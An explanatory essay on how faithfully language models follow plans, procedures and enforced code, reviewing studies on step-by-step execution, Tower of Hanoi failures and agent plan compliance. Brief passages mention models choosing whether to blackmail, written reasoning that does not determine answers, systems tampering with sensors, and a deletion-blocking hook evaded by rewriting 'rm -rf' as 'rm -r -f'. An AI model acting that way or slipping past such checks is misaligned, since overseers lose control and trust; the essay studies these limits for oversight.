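# How faithfully language models follow externally specified plans and programs

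## What it means for a model to follow a plan

Organisations that use language models usually write down in advance what the model should do, such as which questions to ask a caller, which checks must come before a refund, or which headings a report must have. A plan is a description of this kind, fixed before the model generates anything, and a program is a plan precise enough for a computer to execute. Whether models follow a plan depends on where the plan is located and on what counts as following it.

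A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. Software picks a fragment according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Since the picking normally involves chance, the same input can lead to different outputs. The prompt is the text that the model starts from, typically the operator's standing instructions followed by the user's words. Many developers have the model write out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer, and researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the input for whatever comes next.

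Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as language models that use tools in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search or an instruction to run a test. Software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. The recorded sequence of actions and results is called the agent's trajectory.

### A rule for a telephone health line

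Suppose that a telephone health line uses a language model to talk to worried parents. One of its rules concerns fever in very young babies. The NHS's *High temperature (fever) in children*, a public advice page of Britain's health service, lists the cases in which parents should call its 111 advice line urgently. Among them is a baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more, or one whose parent merely thinks that the temperature is high. At that age a fever is much more likely to come from a serious infection than in an older child, as NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)* explains. In a prompt, the rule could be one sentence:

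> If the baby is under three months old and has a temperature of 38 °C or more, or the caller thinks the baby is feverish, tell the caller to get urgent medical advice.

As code, in the programming language Python, it takes a few lines:

```python
def young_baby_rule(age_months, temp_c, seems_hot):
    if age_months >= 3:
        return "NEXT_RULE"
    if seems_hot or (temp_c is not None and temp_c >= 38.0):
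        return "URGENT_ADVICE"
    if temp_c is None:
        return "ASK_TEMPERATURE"
    return "NEXT_RULE"
```

The function takes three inputs (the baby's age, the temperature if anyone has measured it, and the caller's impression) and returns a label for what the health line must do next. Writing it requires decisions that the sentence leaves open, such as what to do when nobody has taken the baby's temperature and whether exactly 38°C counts. The national page gives the threshold as "38C or higher" (`>=` in code), while the Glasgow page gives it as "above 38°C" (`>`). The Glasgow page also exempts babies vaccinated in the last 48 hours, which would need a fourth input. The code above follows the national page.

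### Right answers, matching steps and causes

A mother calls about her ten-week-old baby, whose temperature is 38.4 °C. The model asks for the baby's age and temperature, then tells her to get urgent advice. Four claims about this call are easy to confuse.

The result is correct, but it would have been equally correct if the model had told every parent who called to seek urgent help.

A different claim is that the model's steps match the plan, meaning that every planned step occurs in the planned order and nothing is added. An observer can check this from the trajectory alone. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a compliance score for programming agents. Even when the steps match, the result can still be wrong, because the plan may be bad or the model may carry out a step badly.

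Another claim is that the steps match *because of* the plan. The model has very probably seen advice on infant fever often in training, and it might handle this call the same way without any rule in its prompt. Liu and colleagues observed something similar in software repair. Their standard plan told agents to look through the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. When they deleted the plan from the prompt, most trajectories of Devstral-small, a small coding model, still went through those phases in that order, with some other actions in between.

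The last claim is that the model's written reasoning accurately reports how it reached its answer. For example, the line "the baby is under three months, so the fever rule applies" is an accurate report only if the age and the rule determined the advice. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Chain* that agreement between the written reasoning and the answer does not establish this, because a model can write plausible reasoning and still reach its answer by a shortcut from the input. The faithfulness of reasoning is the degree to which the written reasoning determines the answer.

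### The change-the-plan test

A tester can find out whether a plan causes a model's behaviour by changing the plan, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. Let C(P, X) be the action that plan P requires in situation X. The tester chooses an altered plan P* for which C(P*, X) differs from C(P, X), and runs the model in X under each plan. A model that follows the plan in the causal sense does C(P, X) under P and C(P*, X) under P*.

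For the health line, the tester could lower the threshold in the prompt from 38 °C to 37.5 °C and play a caller whose two-month-old has a temperature of 37.8 °C and seems well. Only the altered rule covers this baby. A model that reassures the caller under both versions is probably using the usual medical threshold it learned in training. In that case, its perfect record on the original rule is no evidence that the rule in the prompt affected its answers.

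Liu and colleagues ran such tests by removing, adding and reordering steps. When the altered plan put patching the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Together with the runs that had no plan, this suggests that the order came largely from training. Conversely, a plan can influence a model that does not keep to it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, matched the standard plan less closely than the other models did, but its success rate fell substantially when the plan was removed.

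Somov and colleagues applied the same logic to checklists and similar structures that a model fills in before it decides. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the structure, so that every edit to the structure implied one right answer. In one task, for example, a chemistry grade is the sum of the checklist items. Across twelve open models, the share of cases in which the decision matched the structure fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average on three of the four datasets when the two had to match after the edit as well as before it.

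Because models sample their outputs, a single changed outcome is weak evidence that altering the plan had an effect, so the tester has to compare rates over many runs. Liu and colleagues ran the unaltered plan three times on 497 tasks, and only 287 to 401 of the tasks, depending on the model, had the same outcome all three times.

If the model's output doesn't change after an edit, the reason is also ambiguous. The model may ignore the edited structure, or it may try to apply it and make a mistake in the computation. When Somov and colleagues had outside code compute the decision, so that the model only had to pass it the edited structure, the gap mostly disappeared. They interpreted this to mean that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the computation, though on code-execution tasks they concluded that the larger models had bypassed the edited trace.

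Edits to a model's reasoning can also be too crude to affect what it does. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports experiments on models that had to decide whether to blackmail someone or to report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences that were written by hand or taken from another model had little effect on the decision, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Replacements resampled from the model itself changed its course more often. A null result from a hand-made edit can therefore understate how much the reasoning matters. This problem is presumably milder for edits to a prompt, which the model did not write.

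### Three places for a plan

An operator can put the plan in the prompt as a standing instruction, as with the one-sentence fever rule. The model then decides every next step. Liu and colleagues call such a plan "only *advisory* and without enforcement". It is one of many influences on the next action, and as a trajectory grows it competes with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning. Before use, the operator can check the sentence for mistakes and run trial conversations, but neither shows what the model will do with a kind of caller that hasn't been tested.

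**A plan can be part of the text the model writes as it works.** The model drafts the plan early on and then, ideally, carries it out. It makes the decisions twice, first about the plan and then about each step. There is also less to test beforehand, because the plan does not exist until the work has begun.

Later steps also may not depend on the plan, because a correct action may follow from the latest observation alone. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had agents write a plan for household tasks in a text-based game, then replayed the same trajectory with and without the exchange that produced the plan. They measured how far the model's internal state differed between the two versions just before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. This drop does not show that the model forgot the plan, because the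 two histories also differed in length and layout, and the replayed text could have reintroduced parts of the plan. In a small exploratory run with Qwen3, another open model, the difference grew over time.

In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta cut old messages from the agent's history to save space. Success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%, and it was 20.7% when they kept the plan but cut the other old messages. Mehta and Datta no longer had the task-level records needed to calculate error margins, so these figures are only descriptive, but they don't support the idea that an agent can work well from a written plan alone.

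A plan is enforced when it runs as a program outside the model, though the program can call the model. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an expert writes the procedure as source code, the code determines which step comes next, and the model handles limited tasks within the procedure, such as interpreting an error log. Anthropic calls systems with such predefined code paths "workflows" and reserves "agents" for systems in which the model directs its own process.

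The code can also check the model by allowing or blocking each step the model proposes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes "hooks", pieces of code that run at fixed points and can block a command before it executes. In one example there, a short script reads the proposed command and returns "deny" if it contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it.

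Qiu and colleagues argue that a prompt telling a model not to repeat restaurants in a travel plan can still fail, whereas a line of code that raises an error whenever a restaurant's identifier is already on the list "cannot be bypassed". That holds if every proposal passes through the check and the identifiers are right. The guarantee covers only what the code literally checks. The deletion script, for example, would miss the same deletion typed as `rm -r -f`, because that command does not contain the forbidden string. Outside code enforces its rules exactly as written, and the operator can test it before anyone relies on it. The operator still needs trial runs to test the model's own contributions, such as turning the caller's words into an age and a temperature.

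### Why the difference matters for oversight

Someone responsible for the health line can read the seven lines under the function's name and see what they do. There are 432 combinations for the under-threes if ages are in whole months and temperatures are either missing or in tenths of a degree from 35 to 42. A computer can run all of them in a moment. If the NHS revises its advice (the page is due for review in January 2027), the operator edits a line and runs the cases again.

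There is no comparable list for the sentence in the prompt. Parents can describe a hot baby in endless ways, so the operator can test only a sample of them. Suppose the model misses the rule in one call out of a hundred. The probability that 300 trial calls reveal no error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trial calls without an error rule out only failure rates much above 1%, and only if the trial calls resemble the real ones. Turning off the model's randomness, as Somov and colleagues did in their experiments, makes the output repeatable for a given wording, but the next caller will use a different wording.

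*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun for the research organisation Ought (2022), is an early argument for supervising how a system works and not only its results. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems break a task into parts that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly. Outcome-based systems are optimised as a whole, and people supervise the final result. Ought claimed little novelty and credited most of what was new to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

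The essay's positive examples come from outside machine learning. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, even though it had never been launched before. Programmers trust an algorithm because they can reason about each line. MuZero, a game-playing system, is a counterexample. It looks modular because it has separate networks for representing the position, predicting what follows and choosing moves. But its developers trained the networks jointly to maximise reward, so a part labelled as a model of the world need not represent the world in a way a person could interpret. Similarly, a paragraph that a language model labels "plan" may not function as one.

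Ought gave two main reasons for preferring process to outcomes. First, some tasks have no usable outcomes. For example, nobody can train a system on the long-term consequences of a vaccine by waiting decades for each result. Second, where outcomes are available, any measure of them is a proxy that may not distinguish things that seem good from things that are good. A sufficiently capable system optimised on the measure will eventually exploit the difference, if necessary by tampering with the sensors. Both reasons apply on a smaller scale to the health line. The operator may never learn what happened to the baby, and if it scores calls by how satisfied parents are when they hang up, it rewards reassuring them even when the advice is wrong.

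Ought conceded that training a system end to end almost always does better on any single measure, and that end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. It hoped that process-based systems could stay process-based by including an evaluating component that rejects any change that would make a part's role less clear. A reader on the Alignment Forum, where the essay also appeared, doubted that anyone maintaining a real system would install such a component while under pressure to improve the overall score. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to last because of cost, since a general-purpose vision network, once trained, can be used in many different robots.

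## Carrying out a stated procedure step by step

Procedural execution is the part of plan-following in which a model carries out stated steps in order and returns the right result. Researchers can isolate it by putting a complete procedure in the prompt and making every step trivial, so that the model needs no outside knowledge and has nothing to decide.

### How small errors accumulate

If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake makes the result wrong, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The success rate falls to one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for any target success rate s, with ln s in place of ln 0.5.

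| Success per step | 5 steps | 95 steps | 196 steps | Length at which half the runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.8% | 0.004% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 38% | 14% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 91% | 82% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 98% | 6,931 |

A model with a tenth of the error rate per step can manage procedures about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that tests made of short tasks understate progress, since a gain from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on them. Errors also accumulate in fairly short procedures. If the health line had ten checks per call and the model got each one right 99% of the time, about one call in ten would contain a mistake.

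Real models may not satisfy the assumptions. Later steps may be harder than earlier ones, one mistake may make the next more likely, or the model may notice and correct a mistake. The formula is mainly useful as a baseline for detecting these effects.

### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. Each test item gave the model two starting numbers and a list of arithmetic steps. One item started from 8 and 7:

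| Step | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the two starting numbers | 15 |
| 2 | Take 7 away from the result of step 1 | 8 |
| 3 | Take 7 away from the result of step 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Take 7 away from the result of step 2 again | 1 |
| 5 | Add 7 to the result of step 3 | 8 |

The correct answer to the five-step procedure is the result of the last step, 8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 8 immediately. Mistral-7B, a small, older model, first answered 12, then worked through all five steps correctly and reached 8, but again gave 12 as its answer.

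The full test had 55,000 items with 5 to 95 steps, in increments of 10, and ordinary code computed the correct answers. On average across all models, the first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Across all lengths, gpt-oss-120b did best with 60%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 with 57% and Kimi-K2.5 with 56%, while Mistral-7B got 1.5%. Accuracy also fell for strong models, with gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2.5 each losing more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures.

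Accuracy also fell when steps could depend on older results. In the easiest version, a step needed only the most recent result. In the hardest, it could use any of the last seven, and the models' accuracy was about 24 points lower on average. Following a rule on the health line requires something similar if the ninth question depends on the caller's answer to the second.

Many failures had causes other than arithmetic errors. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. Some models gave an answer before working through the steps, and others wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of outputs with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 points. Models also rarely recovered from a wrong first answer, and accepting any later answer in the same output raised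 average accuracy by only about 0.03 points.

The prompt may have caused some of these failures, because it required the model to show every intermediate step but also to output only the final answer in its tags. A model that left out the steps was following the second instruction, so the number of written steps is a poor measure of whether the model executed them.

Some of the steps were also difficult. Repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some of the decline with length therefore reflects the difficulty of arithmetic with very large numbers. But Panda and colleagues found that the size of the expected answer did not fully explain the pattern, because its relation to correctness varied between models.

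No single value of p fits the formula to the averages. A 63% success rate over five steps implies p = 0.63^(1/5), or about 0.912. With that p, the models would have solved about 0.02% of the 95-step procedures, but they solved 20%. The 20% rate implies a p of about 0.983, which predicts 92% success over five steps instead of the observed 63%.

The likely reason is that the average mixes very different cases. Suppose that a third of the cases always fail, because the model is too weak or never produces a readable answer, and that the rest have a probability p = 0.988 of getting each step right. This mixture gives 63% at five steps and 21% at 95, close to the real figures, though other mixtures would fit too. The pooled curve can therefore fall steeply at first and then slowly even if no model becomes more reliable as it goes along, so it can't be used to infer a per-step error rate.

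Panda and colleagues ran each configuration once, with randomness turned off, so their error margins of under half a point reflect only the choice of test items. They tested no closed commercial models, so their percentages may not hold for the strongest systems.

### Right turns and right runs

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested models without arithmetic by asking them to act as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by stated rules. The states were nouns and the actions were adjectives, so a rule might send the machine from "cat" to "desk" on the action "red". The words were unrelated in meaning, so the model could not use them to guess the next state. The prompt contained every rule, and on each turn the model received an action and had to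 name the new state.

The experiment used two scores. Turn accuracy measures whether the model applied the rule correctly to the state it was working from, even if that state was already wrong. Task accuracy measures whether every turn so far has been right. A model that makes one mistake on turn 3 and none afterwards has nearly perfect turn accuracy but zero task accuracy from turn 3 onwards. Task accuracy usually matters more to an operator, because once the health line has sent a caller down the wrong branch, handling that branch correctly doesn't help them.

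On machines with four states and five actions, larger Qwen models did better on both scores, but even the largest reached only about 50% task accuracy.

The arrangement of the rules had a large effect on accuracy. Samiei and colleagues compared two machines with 80 rules each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a task accuracy of about 50% on the machine with 2 states and 100% on the machine with 40. By the formula, 50% after 50 steps corresponds to about 98.6% per step. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model could remember its state in both cases but had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. They recommend designing workflows with many simple decisions rather than a few complicated ones. For the health line, this would favour a series of yes-or-no questions over one question with forty possible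 answers. The advice is based on two models and one pair of machines, and they do not report how many runs they averaged.

The model's performance fell sharply when it received two actions in one turn and had to answer immediately. Letting it write down its reasoning recovered much of the loss, because it then recorded the state after the first action before applying the second.

### Errors that breed errors

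In the smaller models, turn accuracy fell as the run went on. This is odd, because turn accuracy doesn't count earlier mistakes against later turns, and the rules are no harder on turn 40 than on turn 4. The growing text may make the relevant rule harder to find. The model's own mistakes, which become part of its input, may also make further mistakes more likely.

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with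 a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's 99 previous answers were wrong. They counted turn 100 as correct if the model correctly updated the total it had been given, even if that total was wrong. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a fully correct history, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most probable way treats a history full of mistakes as a pattern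 to continue.

This is stronger evidence than a falling accuracy curve because the experimenters set the error rate themselves. The evidence from real agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning.

Asking the model to check its earlier work gave mixed results. The checks used up the available input length, and reasoning models made arithmetic errors in them. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, because the model needs only the latest total, but it would be risky in a procedure that depends on an early answer.

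Reasoning models were a clear exception. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their input were all right or all wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This could be because their training rewards right answers, or because the set-up removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the input.

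Models could also do more in a single reply when they reasoned in writing. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, the largest open models failed beyond six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. For GPT-5, this implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per word. These models date from 2025, so current ones can probably do more.

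A model can add a list of numbers in any order, so it can get the right sum without working through them one by one. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of small matrices to multiply, where order matters. The models could not reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they handled considerably longer chains with it.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

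In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size.

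The result that matters here came from a variation in which the prompt also contained an algorithm for solving the puzzle. In Python, it takes six lines:

```python
def solve(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print("move disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
    solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

Performance did not improve and still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were limited in carrying out logical steps as well as in finding a solution.

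In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits largely to the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the study's River Crossing puzzles had no solution and that models scored zero on them. He also argued that a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves might exceed a model's output limit. At about ten tokens per move (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

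The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The output limit cannot explain the main result, because models were already failing with eight disks, which need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen partly conceded this and then argued that models cut their answers short even when they have room left. He cited an output that included a statement about stopping to avoid making the answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50, whereas a model that only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

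Asking for a program changes what the test measures. A correct program shows that the model knows the algorithm, but not that it could carry out the 32,767 moves itself, because a computer does that part. This is a good reason to let software do such work. Lawsen also acknowledged that he had run too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

A separate problem with the claim that models failed to execute the algorithm is that the prompt said they *could* use it as a scratchpad, which left them free to ignore it. Unchanged performance might mean that the models tried to follow the algorithm and failed, or that they went on solving the puzzle in their usual way. The experiment did not test an altered algorithm, which would have distinguished these explanations. The supplied algorithms were also harder to execute than a numbered list. The function above calls itself, so anyone following it by hand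 has to keep track of many unfinished calls at once. The algorithm for a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, was a trial-and-error search, and carrying it out literally can take many more steps than the solution has moves.

Much of the apparent sudden drop in success can come from compounding errors. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so under the pⁿ formula it roughly squares the chance of success. A model with a 90% success rate at one size would fall to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% over the next five disks, even with the same accuracy per move. Sinha and colleagues interpret the puzzle results as this kind of accumulated execution error.

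The actual decline was steeper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If its accuracy there was 95%, compounding alone predicts about 66% with eight disks, but its actual accuracy was close to zero. It also sometimes made its first mistake earlier in a larger puzzle, before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. Self-conditioning cannot explain this, because it takes effect only after an error, and the first error was already enough to fail the puzzle. The models may have worked differently on larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues observed that the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, up to a point, and then wrote less, well before reaching any limit. This gives some support to Lawsen's view that models economise on long tasks, although they made wrong moves and did not just leave moves out.

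A run recorded in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows both kinds of failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle up to move 22. At move 23 it put a disk on top of a smaller one. It then made more invalid moves, and at move 63 it output a claim that the puzzle was solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

### Relaying state through 196 tool calls

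Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, report a more favourable result on a long procedure. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5 digests of short, unfamiliar strings, so the model could not have memorised the answers. MD5 is a fixed procedure that turns a text into a string of 32 characters by changing four large numbers over 64 rounds. A single wrong digit in an early round makes the final string completely different, and there is no known pattern from which a model could guess it.

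In the main version, tools did all the arithmetic, so the experiment tested bookkeeping over a long procedure. In each of 64 rounds, the model called one tool for the round's constants, a second to combine b, c and d, and a third to produce a new number from the results. With two calls to set up and two to finish, this makes 196 calls, nearly all of which depend on earlier ones. The model had to make the calls in the right order, pick the right piece of the message in each round, and copy numbers such as 4023233417 without error. After each round it also had to move d to a, c to d, b to c, and the new number to b.

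On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. By the formula, this corresponds to a success rate of about 99.8% per call. Another 71 runs on the same service never produced a digest, because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted the run during development. Counting these, 21 of 105 runs (20%) succeeded. The success rate for genuine attempts lies between 20% and 62%. On a second service, 73 runs produced only two digests, both wrong. Pai and Xian describe the counts as provisional.

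The model could reach the end of the MD5 task when the software around it returned its earlier reasoning on each turn, but runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls when the software removed that reasoning. Moving the same text into the model's ordinary messages did not help, so the format had to match the one this model uses for reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting history improved accuracy, but their models had filled the history with wrong totals, whereas the tools in the MD5 task always returned exact results for the inputs they received.

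In a harder version, a second copy of the same model replaced the tools. It computed each operation three times and returned the majority answer to the first copy. Pai and Xian report that the pair could produce correct digests and that most individual operations were right, but they give no overall success rate. Correcting every arithmetic error did not fix runs in which the first copy had mixed up the four numbers.

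The most common new error was shifting the values incorrectly. In seven long runs, the model also jumped from round 39 to round 48, which a loop in ordinary code would not do. None of the successful runs skipped these rounds.

Pai and Xian take their results as evidence that a model can manage a long, exact procedure itself and that developers need not always hand control to a fixed program. The correct runs show that a fairly small model can carry out 196 dependent steps under the right conditions. But 13 of the 34 completed runs on the better service ended in a wrong digest. A wrong digest is also a string of 32 characters, so a user could have detected the error only by computing the digest another way.

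## Agents that are given a plan in the prompt

Plans for agents are usually looser than the procedures in the previous section, which stated every step exactly. One step of a plan can take dozens of actions. For example, "Reproduce the bug" gives a programming agent a goal, but the agent still has to work out which test to write, run it, interpret the result and decide when to move on.

### Why a plan can lose influence during a run

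Researchers call the usual version of the agent loop ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting", because the model writes a short thought before each command. A programming agent starts with general instructions, a plan and a bug report, and its input grows with every file it opens and test it runs.

Because the plan is only advisory, the model can follow or ignore it each time it writes a command. If the opening prompt has 1,000 tokens, including a 100-token plan, and each turn adds another 1,000, the plan's share of the input falls from 10% at the start to about 0.25% after 40 turns. The smaller share alone need not matter, because a model can pick out one relevant sentence from a long text. But the latest error message is often more relevant to the next command than a general instruction is. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents therefore respond more to recent results and less to the plan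 as a run goes on.

They examined this and other explanations in 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a program that connects a language model to a code repository and executes its commands. Most of the tasks were 497 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, none of which is a leading model today. The standard plan had four phases: navigate, reproduce, patch and validate.

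### Scoring compliance

To compare a trajectory with the plan, software first labelled each action. Reading files counted as navigation and changing the application's code as patching. Writing or running a new test counted as reproduction before the first patch and as validation afterwards. Running the repository's existing tests was a separate activity, outside the standard plan. Two researchers also labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Fleiss' kappa across the three sets of labels was 0.99, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

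Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and T the set of activities that occur in the trajectory. The scores are:

- **Phases covered:** |Φ ∩ T| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- **Order kept:** L / |Φ|, where L is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order.
- **No extra phases:** |Φ| / |Φ ∪ T|, which falls below 1 if the agent does something outside the plan.
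- **Overall compliance:** the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

For example, an agent might reproduce the bug, then navigate, then patch, but never validate. It covers three of the four phases, which gives 0.75. At most two of its phases are in the planned order (navigate and patch, or reproduce and patch), which gives 2/4 = 0.5. It does nothing outside the plan, so the last score is 1. Overall compliance is ∛(0.75 × 0.5 × 1), or about 0.72.

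This formula penalises a missing phase twice, because the order score also divides by the number of planned phases. An agent that navigates, patches and validates in the right order but skips one of the four planned phases gets 0.75 for both order and coverage, and 0.83 overall. An agent that completes all four phases but swaps the first two gets 0.91, losing about half as much.

The scores also don't measure how well or how often the agent does something. Opening one file counts as navigation just as much as reading fifty files. Once each phase has occurred, the agent can repeat phases in any order without losing points.

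### What happened when the plan changed

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small covered nearly all the phases in the right order but also ran existing tests, which the plan did not mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but it frequently skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan least.

Long inputs don't seem to explain these differences. Devstral-small's trajectories had about 86 distinct actions and DeepSeek-R1's about 14. If agents departed from the plan mainly because the plan had less influence as the input grew, the model with the longest trajectories should have complied least, but it didn't.

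The other seven settings changed the plan or how often the agent saw it. The table omits DeepSeek-R1 in the four settings where failed commands make its results hard to interpret.

| Change | What the agents did | Effect on tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small mostly kept the standard order; both DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | Fell for all four models |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs | Fell |
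| Validation removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often validated anyway | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at start and end | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran them | Fell a little for these two, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change | Little change |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced first | Fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 to 196 |
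| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others changed little | Rose for all four models |

Results under the changed plans confirm that agents often match a plan because of habits from training. When the plan put patching first, Devstral-small's order score on solved tasks was 0.75, the same score an agent would get by keeping to the old order. Devstral-small also has a habit of running existing tests. It scored 0.80 for avoiding extra phases under the standard plan with reminders, and 1.00 when the plan included those tests. Adding a habit to the plan can therefore raise this score without any change in the agent's behaviour.

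However, the scores for the reordered plan may understate compliance, because the labelling rules count a new test as reproduction only if it comes before the first patch. If an agent followed the instructions by patching first and then writing a reproduction test, that test would apparently have been counted as validation. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent disobeyed the plan, although the recorded order of Devstral-small's actions does show that it reproduced bugs before patching.

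Habit did not explain all of the results, because Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan. The shortened plan therefore partly suppressed a useful habit, and both models solved fewer tasks. DeepSeek-V3 usually skipped reproduction even when told to do it, but it also did worse when the plan didn't mention it. The wording of a plan can evidently affect how an agent works even if the agent doesn't carry out the planned steps.

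Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. This is plausible for a model that partly obeys, because a plan with only three phases discourages it from taking the fourth, whereas a model without a plan falls back on its complete routine. But the DeepSeek-R1 results are weak evidence for this comparison. With reproduction removed, the model wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 of the 497 tasks, so the software could not execute them and the runs ended after repeated errors. Adding a summary step led to the same failure in 413 tasks, even though that step comes last and does not change how the agent is asked to repair the bug. Runs without validation and runs with added tests had the same problem. The model seems more likely to have been sensitive to small changes in its prompt than to have needed the original plan to reason well.

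Random variation also makes small differences hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 solved five more tasks under the reordered plan, but this gain disappeared among tasks with stable results across the three standard-plan runs, where its success rate went from 38.3% to 38%.

### Does following the plan lead to success?

For all four models, removing the standard plan reduced the number of solved tasks, which is good evidence that having the plan helped. Whether runs that kept closer to the plan were also more successful is a separate question, and here the answer depended on the model:

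| Model | Compliance on solved tasks, compared with unsolved ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Higher | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Higher | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Slightly higher | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | Slightly lower | 0.285 |

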